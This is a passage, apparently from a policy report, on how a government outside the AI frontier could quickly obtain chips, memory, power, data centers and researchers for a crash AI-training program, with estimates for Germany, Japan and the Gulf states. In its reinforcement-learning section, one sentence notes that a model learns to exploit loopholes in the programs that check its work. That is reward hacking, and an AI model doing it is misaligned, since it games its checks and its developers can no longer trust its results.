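TSMC has expanded much faster since, but demand has grown too. In October it had nearly 20 plants in development and expected to more than double its 2-nanometer capacity in 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Its second Arizona fab should reach high-volume production in the third quarter of 2027. The machines for these plants are also becoming scarce. ASML, the Dutch market leader in chipmaking equipment, has many orders for 2028, and some customers already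 want to order for 2029 and 2030, according to onvista's *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026).

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a fab takes two to three years to build, with another one to two years after that, and told investors that there are "no shortcuts", according to SemiWiki. TSMC is somewhat faster where it already has a large site. In October, it announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, and it plans volume production there in the first half of 2028, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*.

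Buying older chips doesn't avoid the shortage. TSMC makes Blackwell on a variant of its 5-nanometer process, and TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that TSMC is converting 5-nanometer tools to make 3-nanometer chips. Older chips also need the same memory and packaging as new ones.

### Memory, packaging and servers

The dies need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to supply them with data fast enough. HBM consists of stacked memory dies and takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as conventional memory. Only Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make it in quantity.

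All three memory makers have sold much of their future output. CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reports that Samsung has allocated its entire 2027 production of HBM4, the newest type of high-bandwidth memory, and expects the shortage to get worse that year and last into 2028. The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028* reports that Micron has committed over 75 percent of its planned output for fiscal 2027, and that some of its contracts run to 2031.

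Sources differ on how much of SK Hynix's future output is already committed. CNews describes the company as effectively sold out until 2029 and puts demand for HBM at about twice the supply. Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports only that long-term agreements cover more than half of planned capacity in 2027 and 2028. Both could be true if customers have reserved more than they have signed for, so the rest may not be available to a new buyer. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). One of its new plants, which costs $13 billion, won't open until that year.

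Packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks into one unit. Nearly every major AI chip depends on TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS. CNAS cited a description of CoWoS capacity as "tight but easing" in the spring, but by autumn it no longer seemed to be easing. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) still listed it as in short supply in September. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported that equipment that used to arrive in three to six months was taking as long as eight. Testing slows output further, since a Blackwell chip reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as a chip from the previous generation.

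Finally, manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers, together with ordinary processors, networking chips and storage. These parts compete for the same factories. According to CNAS, the prices of some conventional memory rose by more than 600 percent in 2025, and those of storage chips by more than 300 percent. Meta decided to run some older data centers for longer because it couldn't get new servers fast enough.

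So few companies work at each stage of the AI supply chain that a buyer has almost no alternative suppliers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared this with the nuclear industry. Each dual-use (civilian and military) good that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. A state that wanted centrifuge parts could hope to find a less scrupulous supplier, but only three companies supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and all of them have more orders than they can fill.

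A crash program would need only a small part of world output. Industry estimates in the Tom's Hardware article put TSMC's packaging capacity at over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 for 2027. If about 15 Blackwell-size packages fit on a wafer, packaging 300,000 chips would take less than a week of the 2026 capacity, and 3 million would take about two months. The factories could supply a crash program, but only if other customers gave up their places in the queue.

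### Ordering and outbidding

A government would normally order from Nvidia or from a server maker, and Nvidia would decide when to deliver. Chen reports that Nvidia and Apple dominate the allocation of TSMC's advanced capacity, so Nvidia has more AI chips to sell than any other company. Leicht thinks Nvidia wants a wider range of buyers, though it may not have enough chips even for its best customers. The US government would also have to permit the export.

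Nvidia can redirect production within months. In March 2026, after regulatory uncertainty had stalled sales of its H200 chip to China, it moved the TSMC capacity for that chip to Vera Rubin chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had confirmed orders. A new state program would have to offer Nvidia the same certainty, probably by paying in advance and promising to take the chips whatever happened. Unless Nvidia gave it priority, a large order placed in December 2026 for chips with HBM4 would probably have to wait until 2028, because customers have already claimed so much of the 2027 supply of that memory.

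A crash program could easily afford to pay more for chips, but it may not be able to buy the extra manufacturing capacity. Customers who want TSMC capacity beyond their allocation may face premiums, which could raise some costs by as much as 25 percent, according to Tom's Hardware. CNAS points out that long-term contracts have made some capacity unavailable at any price, and that TSMC reportedly turned down requests for more from Nvidia and Broadcom. A government that approached TSMC directly is unlikely to do better than those companies.

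A rich government can pay other customers to give up their places in the production queue. Phone makers look like the most promising sellers. AI companies have outbid them before, and Samsung's analysts expect phone shipments to fall by more than 10 percent in 2026 because memory has become expensive. Switching from phone chips to AI chips would still take time, since a fab can't put Nvidia dies on wafers it has already started for a phone.

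A state could also buy a company that already has chips. According to onvista, the consulting firm Gartner expects 80 percent of "neoclouds", companies that specialize in running AI data centers, to fail or be taken over in the coming years. A bankrupt neocloud would come with installed chips, power and technicians, so buying one would be the fastest way to buy chips in large numbers. But many of the chips would be in another country, and the neocloud's customers would have contracts to use them.

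A government that starts its program during a slump would find chips much more easily. Memory makers have gone through repeated cycles of shortage and overbuilding, which reduced their number from over 20 in the 1990s to three, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, notes that overcapacity could return. But a crash program starts in response to a crisis, and a crisis over access to AI is more likely when demand for AI, and so for chips, is high. The safer plan is to sign long-term supply contracts now, as large memory buyers do, and to resell chips or computing time if no crisis comes.

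### Renting

Renting is cheaper than buying, and a program could start within days. The rent for a B200, a Blackwell chip, rose from about $4.40 an hour in January 2026 to over $5.04 in mid-March, according to data that CNAS cites. At the March price, 73,500 chips for 90 days would cost $800 million. A mid-sized government could easily afford that, but finding the chips is much harder. Rents normally fall as newer chips arrive, yet even the H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than several years earlier.

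Large training runs also need chips that sit close together and share a very fast network. A government that rents 500 chips in one place and 2,000 in another can't easily combine them into one training cluster. Scattered chips are still useful for small experiments, running AI agents and producing worked solutions for post-training, so researchers could work on rented chips while they wait for a cluster of their own.

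Leicht would spend about $25 billion to rent chips and take over public supercomputers until the coalition's own data centers open. He expects this to give the coalition more computing power for research than a major frontier developer has, which seems too optimistic. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent xAI's Colossus cluster, so $25 billion would cover 20 months of one such deal, if a second cluster of that size were for rent. Most large clusters belong to American companies, and a foreign government would be bidding against their best customers. The owner, or the owner's government, could also end the lease in the middle of a training run.

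### Requisitioning

The only chips a government can obtain in days without anyone's consent are those already in the country. It can start with the ones it owns. Leicht proposes merging government-owned supercomputers and taking them away from the scientists who use them. This is politically unpleasant but simple, because the state already controls the buildings and employs or pays the operators. But many public machines are small by AI standards. A cluster of 20,000 Blackwell chips could repeat a training run of GPT-5's estimated size in 44 days, but would need 11 months for one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

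Privately owned chips could add much more. CNAS notes that most exported American AI chips go to American companies building data centers abroad, so foreign companies likely own a large share of the chips in an allied country. A government at odds with Washington might be tempted to seize them.

A state that seized a foreign-owned data center would gain less than the number of chips suggests. The owner runs the data center through its own software, partly from abroad, and could lock the machines or erase their configuration before local engineers took over. Nvidia chips would work again once those engineers had installed standard software, but Google's chips depend much more on software and expertise that Google keeps in-house. Some clusters are used to serve finished models to customers and lack the network needed for training. A bill passed by a US House committee in March 2026 would require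 exported chips to have a means of verifying their location, so the US government could easily see where they had gone.

The larger problems with seizing an American company's chips come afterwards. The country should expect no more deliveries, spare parts or repairs, and chips fail steadily under heavy use. Seizure would also cut off the company's customers, such as hospitals and ministries, which the program may be meant to protect. It can work once, so it suits a government that believes a single training run will be enough. Alternatively, the state could leave ownership alone and force the operator to rent it the chips at a fixed price. This might keep the staff and the supply of spare parts, but the operator's home government could still forbid it to comply.

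### Making chips in Japan

Of the countries outside the frontier that this report considers, Japan has the most serious plan to make its own advanced chips. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with $15 billion in state backing, wants to produce 2-nanometer chips in Chitose, Hokkaido. By July 2026 it had a prototype and a working extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits, but no customer had committed to buying in volume, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). *Rapidus expands Hokkaido chip hub with packaging and analysis* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company is also adding advanced packaging next to its pilot line. If that works, Japan could do two of the main production steps at one site.

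On December 3, Rapidus postponed mass production of some chips to the year ending March 2029 or later (CNA, *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*). The delayed chips are the ones a crash program would want. Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that Rapidus will start with standard chips for uses such as cars and robots between October 2027 and March 2028. Chips for AI data centers will come later because they require a more complex design kit, the set of rules and building blocks that chip designers need to adapt a product to a particular factory.

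Even that date marks only the start of production. A new fab usually discards many defective dies at first, and Rapidus has never manufactured anything in volume. Customers worry about this too. An executive quoted in Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) feared that a company that left TSMC for Rapidus couldn't go back if the move failed. The Japanese government could get around customers' worries by becoming the first large customer itself, but it would still need an AI chip design, and adapting one to a new process takes a year or more.

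TSMC's plants in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, are a more reliable prospect. The first already mass-produces chips for cameras, cars and industrial equipment, but on much older processes. The second will use 3-nanometer technology and should begin volume production in 2028, according to TrendForce. Nvidia's Vera Rubin uses the same generation of technology, so the plant could in principle make the logic dies for frontier AI chips. TSMC would decide which customers get the dies, and they would have to be packaged abroad unless Rapidus or another company in Japan could do it. If the Japanese government commandeered the plant, it would also need TSMC's engineers to keep it running and Nvidia's permission, or at least its design files, to make an Nvidia chip.

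Memory is another gap, because neither Rapidus nor the Kumamoto plants will make HBM. Kioxia, Japan's own large memory producer, makes flash chips for storage. The obvious domestic source is Micron's memory plant in Hiroshima, but Micron is an American company with long-term obligations to other customers. A program that starts now will have to use imported chips for its first training runs. Japanese factories can supply replacements and later expansions from 2028 or 2029 at best.

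### Germany and the option of a new fab

Germany has even less to draw on. TSMC has started building a fab in Dresden, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. When TSMC announced the project in 2023, with Bosch, Infineon and NXP as partners, it planned to make 12- to 28-nanometer chips for cars and industry, starting in 2027. The plant will help German carmakers in a shortage but adds almost nothing to Germany's AI latency. Nvidia's V100, its leading AI chip of 2017, was a 12-nanometer design with about a twentieth of Blackwell's peak speed. Replacing 75,000 Blackwell chips would take 1.5 million chips like the V100 and about five times as much electricity, and each chip would still need HBM and advanced packaging from Asia.

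A government with enough money might consider building an advanced fab from scratch. Elon Musk is attempting something similar with Terafab, a project of Tesla and SpaceX. He aims for a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, but admits the dates are very uncertain. China has worked on its own AI chips for years under American export controls. In mid-2025 a US official estimated that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, a fraction of Chinese demand. CEPA reports that Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its best chip in 2026.

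Leicht's coalition is supposed to have a frontier model by the end of 2028, but by Wei's figures, a fab begun in December 2026 would not be fully useful until sometime between late 2029 and late 2031.

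## Building data centers and supplying electricity

AI chips can't run until they are in a building with enough electricity and cooling. Time to power is the time from the approval of a data center project until its chips are running, and in some countries it is longer than the wait for the chips.

### How much power the chips need

Leicht estimates that 3 million Blackwell-class chips would need 5–6 gigawatts, or 1.7–2 kilowatts each. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The estimate looks somewhat low. Each building at OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, has about 50,000 Blackwell chips and 103 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. That is almost 2.1 kilowatts per chip.

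IT power is the power used by the computing hardware alone, and cooling requires additional power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates a site's peak demand by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for Google, Amazon and similar operators, and by 1.4 for most others. A program should therefore plan for 2.5 to 2.9 kilowatts per chip.

| Chips | Purpose | IT power | Peak demand with cooling |
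|---|---|---|---|
| 75,000 | One 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 155 MW | 185–215 MW |
| 300,000 | A program built around that run | 620 MW | 740–865 MW |
| 3 million | Leicht's coalition | 6.2 GW | 7.4–8.7 GW |

Leicht's 3 million chips would draw about 8 gigawatts. Japan generates about 120 gigawatts on average, based on the estimate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* that 30 gigawatts is about a quarter of the country's generation. Average demand is roughly 55 gigawatts in Germany, 50 in Saudi Arabia and just under 20 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The chips would take 7 percent of Japan's electricity, about 15 percent of Germany's or Saudi Arabia's, and more than 40 percent of the UAE's. This is one reason Leicht would spread them over several countries.

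A program with 300,000 chips would need less than 2 percent of the electricity in Japan, Germany or Saudi Arabia, and about 4 percent in the UAE. Any of the four could generate that much, but delivering it to one place is harder. The largest AI data center in the world in November 2026, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 1,037 megawatts of IT power. The 300,000-chip program would need 60 percent of that, and Leicht's coalition would need six such sites.

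### Carnegie's estimates of time to power

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, compares ten countries as places to build AI data centers: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. It models the costs and revenues of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center with Blackwell chips over 12 years. In the model, a one-year delay lowers the value of a US data center by about $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity lowers it by $441 million.

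Most of the ten countries need two to three years to get the first chips running. The table shows the two fastest and the three slowest.

| Country | Months to first operation | What the study says about the country |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 | Officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first |
| United States | 24 | Companies build in permissive states such as Texas and often generate their own power |
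| United Kingdom | 34 | A grid connection takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere |
| South Korea | 40 | More than half of recent power upgrades have run late |
| Germany | 42 | The grid is among Europe's most congested, and existing data centers have used up capacity in hubs like Frankfurt |

The study calls these figures "roughly median estimates", but they involve a lot of judgment. The American figure has the best support. For 20 US sites in Epoch AI's database, the team measured the time from announcement or land clearing to first operation. Sites that mainly generated their own power averaged 13 months, and sites that relied on the grid averaged 25. The team raised these to 18 and 30 months because grid queues have grown and Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects. The average of the two adjusted figures is 24 months.

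The team had fewer projects to draw on for other countries and describes its confidence in those estimates as moderate to low. Its estimate for grid-connected projects in India depends mainly on two data centers by one company. The UAE figure comes largely from one unfinished project, Stargate UAE, and leaves out any delay from the war in Iran. The German figure could easily be off by half a year or more, though Germany would probably still be among the slowest countries.

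The estimates also leave out the time a government without a site would need to find one and get it approved. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count from when a project has its land and energy permits to when the first chips run. They assume it takes another year before all 100 megawatts are in use.

Larger sites take longer to fill. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large facilities in Epoch AI's database take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of 2–2.5 years from clearing the land to reaching one gigawatt.

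The Carnegie study doesn't cover Japan or Saudi Arabia, so estimates for them have to be based on similar countries. Saudi Arabia resembles the UAE in the ways that matter most, with a state-controlled utility, plenty of gas and land, and a government that can overrule local objections. About two years is a reasonable guess for Saudi Arabia, though it is at least as uncertain as the UAE figure.

Like South Korea, Japan has expensive land, dense cities and almost no gas of its own. Unusually, its grid is also split between two frequencies, 50 hertz in the east and 60 hertz in the west. The converter stations between them can carry only a few gigawatts, so spare power in one half is of limited use to a data center in the other. Under normal rules, building a data center and supplying its power would probably take three years or a little more.

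### What fills the months

Permits can take days or years, depending on the authority. Texas approved ten gas turbines for the Abilene site 11 days after the application. An industry operator told the Carnegie team that permitting usually runs in parallel at several sites, and that outside firms often obtain the permits and sell the approved sites to the big technology companies. The operator also said that obtaining electricity causes more delay than permitting.

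Most delays come from the grid connection. Before a grid operator connects a large new customer, it checks whether its lines and substations could carry the extra load in the busiest hours of the year. If not, it usually upgrades them first. Meanwhile, applicants wait in a queue that contains many speculative and duplicate requests. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two thirds of data center requests "vanish" when developers have to pay.

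The upgrades need large transformers, which reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines. Manufacturers build each one to order. Before the pandemic, buyers in North America waited one year. They now wait more than two years on average, and sometimes five.

Gas turbines for generating power on site are also scarce. Turbines of about 50 megawatts or more take two to three years or longer to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, says it has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner, but they are becoming scarcer too.

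Construction is comparatively quick, but Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans can't remove that much heat, so builders run liquid through metal plates on the chips and install large cooling units outside. A government that took over an ordinary data center would gain a building and a grid connection, but would have to replace most of the cooling.

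### What an emergency government could shorten

Private companies already have strong reasons to build quickly, since a 100-megawatt Blackwell data center earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Extra government money would therefore add little speed. A government can help more by changing the rules and deciding which projects go first.

The wait for permits is the easiest delay to shorten. A government with emergency powers can approve a site in days and deal with environmental objections later. It can also move its project to the front of the grid queue, which delays other applicants but requires no new equipment if the local grid has spare capacity.

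Even a crowded grid has spare capacity most of the time, because operators design it for the busiest hours. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could accommodate some 110 gigawatts of new data centers if these cut their demand 1 percent of the time. AI training is well suited to this, since engineers can save a run's progress, pause it for an evening and resume. A crash program that accepted interruptions could therefore connect its data centers before the grid operator finished its upgrades. Planners might misjudge the load and cause blackouts, so the government would have to accept some risk on behalf of everyone else on the grid.

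Equipment is harder to speed up, because a government can't shorten the time it takes to build a transformer. It can, however, order that one nearly finished for another customer go to the program instead. Germany and Japan are well placed to do this, because Siemens Energy makes large turbines and transformers in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries makes large turbines in Japan. The Carnegie team warns that this kind of central control could go wrong when technology moves so fast. That risk matters less in a crash program, which values speed above efficiency, but the diverted transformer might have been meant for a power station that the program will need a year later.

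The Gulf states would gain less from emergency rules because their officials can already do most of these things in ordinary times. Emergency rules would therefore narrow the gap between Germany and the UAE.

### The fastest builds

A few American sites show how fast data centers can physically be built. The times in the table are measured from the first visible work on each site, except for New Carlisle, where the Carnegie study doesn't give a starting point.

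| Site | First large block of chips | Around 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Memphis | 139 MW after 4 months | Smaller site (340 MW) |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 239 MW after 8 months | 490 MW after 13 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | – | Nearly 500 MW within 18 months |
| Stargate, Abilene | 103 MW after 16 months | 412 MW after 24 months, 618 MW after 27 |

Elon Musk claimed that his company xAI took 122 days from start to finish to bring 100,000 H100 chips online at its Colossus 1 data center (Fortune, 2024). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* largely confirms this, dating the first work on the site to April 24, 2024, and the full 100,000 chips to September 2, 131 days later. Before construction, others had told xAI to expect two years. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, who cites Nvidia.

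xAI saved most of this time by skipping steps. It moved into an empty Electrolux factory, so it already had a building. It brought in mobile gas generators rather than wait for the grid, and it ran turbines before it had formal air permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the site unrepresentative for that reason. It is a better guide to a crash program, since a government could do legally what xAI did without permits.

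Colossus 2 was built even faster for its size. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the site took six months to reach 200 megawatts, while comparable clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15 months. Satellite images suggest it took closer to eight months, and the site already had a building when work began. xAI put its turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

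Reports give different construction times for Abilene because they measure between different milestones. The Carnegie study gives 13 months for the first phase in one passage and 16 in another. By Epoch AI's dates, the first racks arrived in June 2025, 13 months after land clearing in May 2024, and the first building was in full operation 16 months after land clearing. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* counts 12 months from the start of vertical construction and mentions thousands of people working around the clock.

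Abilene already had a 200-megawatt substation, also an advantage, which had been in place since 2022 and could power the first two buildings after an expansion in 2024. None of these fast projects had to wait for a new grid connection before switching on its first chips. The lower bounds, 4–8 months at a site with an existing building and 12–16 months for new buildings, therefore apply only where power is already available or can come from generators.

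### Generating power on site

Some data centers generate power on site with their own turbines or engines, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. In the United States, this equipment usually takes one to two years to obtain, but the first chips can still come online a year or more sooner than they would with grid power.

Renting turbines is quicker, but the rental market is small. Cleanview reports that the turbine rental company Solaris has committed about 1,140 megawatts to xAI, two thirds of its order book. A government that wanted 600 megawatts at short notice would have to outbid companies like xAI or take generators already in the country. Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it, arrive in three to four months but cost much more. A crash program could accept the higher price, but manufacturers would need to have enough fuel cells to sell.

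On-site gas generation works well up to several hundred megawatts. At gigawatt scale, reliability becomes a problem, and few contractors have experience with such plants. A data center without a grid connection also needs spare turbines and batteries, because without them a single failure could stop the training run. Most operators therefore use on-site gas as a temporary supply until the grid connection is ready.

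Fuel is a minor problem in the Gulf and a manageable one in Germany. A site drawing 650 megawatts from gas engines that are 40 percent efficient would burn about 14 terawatt-hours of gas a year, less than 2 percent of German gas consumption. Japan imports its gas by ship and its pipeline network is patchy, so it would have to build the site near an import terminal or an existing gas power station.

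### Taking over industrial connections

The quickest way to get grid power is to build on a site that is already connected. OpenAI's planned data center in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw grid power because the Foxconn plant there already has a substation, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. The site is unlikely to exceed 300 megawatts.

Leicht suggests building in former industrial areas with strong power connections in Germany and perhaps Britain. Few industries use enough electricity to be worth taking over. An aluminum smelter that makes 160,000 tons a year, at about 14 megawatt-hours per ton, draws around 255 megawatts continuously. Its grid connection could power about 90,000 Blackwell chips, more than the 75,000 needed for a 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the smelter has already closed, the government only has to secure the connection before another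 buyer does. If it is still operating, the country loses the aluminum and has to compensate the owner and the workers.

Closed power stations are another option. Germany shut its last three nuclear plants in 2023, and each had a grid connection for more than a gigawatt. But those connections carried power away from the site, so engineers would have to check whether the surrounding grid could deliver that much power to it.

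### Splitting training across sites

A program can spread its chips over several sites if no single site has enough power. Only the largest training run needs a big cluster. A cluster of 75,000 chips needs 155 megawatts of IT power in one place, which is well within the capacity of one large industrial connection.

A single training run can also use several sites. Each site trains a full copy of the model on different text, and the sites then combine their adjustments to the weights. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, every exchange transfers 2 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries one terabit per second. If a training step takes 20 seconds, exchanging after every step would nearly double the training time. To reduce the delay, engineers can send data while the chips are computing or exchange less often, but with less frequent exchanges the model usually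 learns less from the same amount of compute.

Epoch AI expects leading companies to keep training in single data centers for the next two years, since these are growing fast enough and every extra site adds points where a run can fail. For Germany or Japan, however, splitting training across three sites with existing 200-megawatt connections may be better than waiting until 2031 for one 600-megawatt connection.

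### The first 500 megawatts in Germany

Suppose the German government decides in December 2026 to build data centers with 500 megawatts of IT power. They would hold about 240,000 Blackwell chips and draw 600–700 megawatts including cooling, a little over 1 percent of average German electricity demand.

Under normal rules, finding a site and getting permits might optimistically take six months. Carnegie estimates another 42 months until the first chips run. Filling the remaining buildings would take about another year, judging by Abilene, which went from 103 to 618 megawatts in just under 12 months. The total is 60 months, so the 500 megawatts would be ready at the end of 2031.

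In an emergency program, the government would choose two or three sites that already have strong grid connections, such as a closed smelter or power station, approve them by decree and order the cooling equipment on the same day. Germany moved this fast in 2022, when it built gas import terminals within ten months. Construction would begin in the second or third month, with crews working in shifts around the clock.

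The first 100 megawatts might take 8–12 months from then. The lower figure is how long Colossus 2 took and assumes the site already has a usable building. The upper figure is how long Abilene took from the start of vertical construction. If the grid connection were late, diesel generators could power the first building for a few weeks, burning about 30 tank trucks of fuel a day. The remaining 400 megawatts would follow in 8–10 months.

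| Stage | Normal rules | Emergency rules |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 6 months | 1–2 months |
| First 100 MW | 42 months | 8–12 months |
| Remaining 400 MW | 12 months | 8–10 months |
| Total | 60 months | 17–24 months |
| Ready by | December 2031 | May to December 2028 |

The emergency estimate depends mostly on the existing connections. If the sites needed new large transformers and the government couldn't divert any from other customers, the wait alone could exceed two years. New large turbines would take about as long or longer. In either case, the last buildings would probably not be running until well into 2029. Inexperience could also cause delays, because no German contractor has built an AI data center of this size, and the companies that have are busy in the United States.

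Even a program that finished in 2029 would save more than two years compared with normal rules. In the better case, electricity would stop being the main constraint on a German program, because a large order for chips with the newest memory would probably not arrive before 2028 either. Under normal rules, those chips could arrive up to three years before the last buildings were ready.

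## Recruiting researchers and acquiring unpublished know-how

A German program that started in December 2026 would probably not have large deliveries of chips, or the buildings to put them in, until 2028. In the meantime it could hire people and let them practice on smaller models. How much they would have to learn depends on how much of the leading developers' knowledge has stayed inside those companies.

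### What the papers leave out

Published papers explain the basic method of training a language model well enough for a competent team to repeat it, but they contain fewer details every year. According to the newsletter Analytics Drift's summary of Stanford's AI Index, 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 came without training code. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped disclosing how much data they train on.

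Much of the unpublished detail concerns data. A developer has to decide which texts to keep, how often to repeat the good ones and when in training to use them. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained its MAI-Thinking-1 model without any open-source training datasets, then put more weight on science, mathematics and code to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. A competitor who knows only this still needs many small training runs to find the right proportions.

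In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Each task needs an environment, such as a copy of a software project with a bug in it and a hidden program that checks the repair. In a common method that DeepSeek published, the training program compares each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that group. If the model solves a task 1 percent of the time, 85 percent of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. If the checking program has a loophole, the model learns to exploit it. Engineers need thousands of tasks at the right level of difficulty, with checks that are hard to cheat, and they have to replace the tasks as the model improves.

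A program could buy some of this know-how. Barber and Denain, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments within a year. Surge AI's *Frontier Data, Off the Shelf* advertises ready-made data and environments by the same experts who work for frontier developers. A program could order these on its first day if the US government let Surge sell them.

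Large training runs also break down often. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024 and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 75,000 chips would stop about every 40 minutes. The team has to find the faulty part quickly, restart from a recent saved copy of the model, and distinguish hardware faults from mathematical instabilities that can ruin the model. Engineers learn most of this on the job, and few people have worked on clusters of that size.

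How to choose which experiments to run is even harder to write down. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and no developer can afford to test every idea at full size. Leicht says researchers expect a project's success to depend on its leaders' "research taste", so he would recruit the leaders first and let them attract the other researchers.

### What the know-how is worth

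Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate know-how from computing power. They took 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025 and explained each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + b · log C + period + developer + remainder.

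Here *y* is the score and *C* is the training compute. The period term measures progress shared by all developers, the developer term measures a company's efficiency, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the left side, which raises a model's score from 50 to 69 percent.

At the frontier, compute explained 80–90 percent of performance. But DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got 60 times as much. Microsoft's figure comes largely from small models that it trained partly on the outputs of stronger ones, so DeepSeek's is the better guide. A team no more efficient than the small developers would need about 170,000 chips for a run that DeepSeek's engineers could do with 75,000. If algorithms improve at the cautious rate, the team could instead wait ten months for better published methods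 to make up the difference.

The study probably understates the value of know-how at the frontier. Only experienced companies have carried out the largest runs, so their skill at managing huge clusters appears in the equation as an effect of compute. The data also end before reinforcement learning on long tasks became a large part of training. But even good teams misjudge some runs, so a new program should expect at least one disappointing one. Among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

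### How know-how spreads, and what would stop it

Researchers carry much of this knowledge from one employer to the next. Leicht calls hiring them "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage" and thinks it keeps the American developers close to one another. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law can protect specific information but can't stop people from using general methods and experience in their next job.

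*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces AI workers' moves between firms in 535 million employment records from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of hiring firms received 73 percent of AI hires in 2022, up from 56 percent in 2010. However, about 27 percent of the firms most central to this network in the United States dropped out of that group each year, compared with under 10 percent in other kinds of work, so a newcomer can join them. In Europe the most central firms were the consultancies Accenture and Capgemini, followed by Airbus, Siemens and Volkswagen. A European program that recruited locally would find many people who apply AI and few who have trained a frontier model.

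A recruit's previous employer also affects how much know-how they bring. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) argues that people learn the practical side of AI work mainly in organizations that experiment a lot and let developers work closely with users. Staff from rigid, top-down companies have less to pass on.

Open releases are the second-best source of know-how. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* describes how a team built Tülu 3, an open recipe for post-training, between mid-July and November 21, 2024, mostly by combining methods that others had published. Four months is a useful planning figure, although this team already had two earlier recipes to build on. The article also mentions asking friends at frontier companies how typical this experience is. Such informal reports can save a program months, because a team that knows an approach worked elsewhere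 has reason to try it again after a first failure.

Each of these channels could become less useful. Leicht expects poaching to become less effective as companies divide their research among isolated teams, and as AI agents reduce how much staff need to tell one another. Recruits' knowledge also goes out of date. If methods become three times as compute-efficient each year, a researcher who left a frontier company a year ago could be missing up to a threefold improvement. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) considers a future in which the leaders keep their new methods to themselves. Followers would then catch up much more slowly, but they would still catch up in the long run if some progress was shared.

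### Leicht's staffing model

Leicht would organize the program like a private AI company, with three tiers of staff and personnel costs of about $65 billion over four years. The last column of the table shows his totals divided by the number of people.

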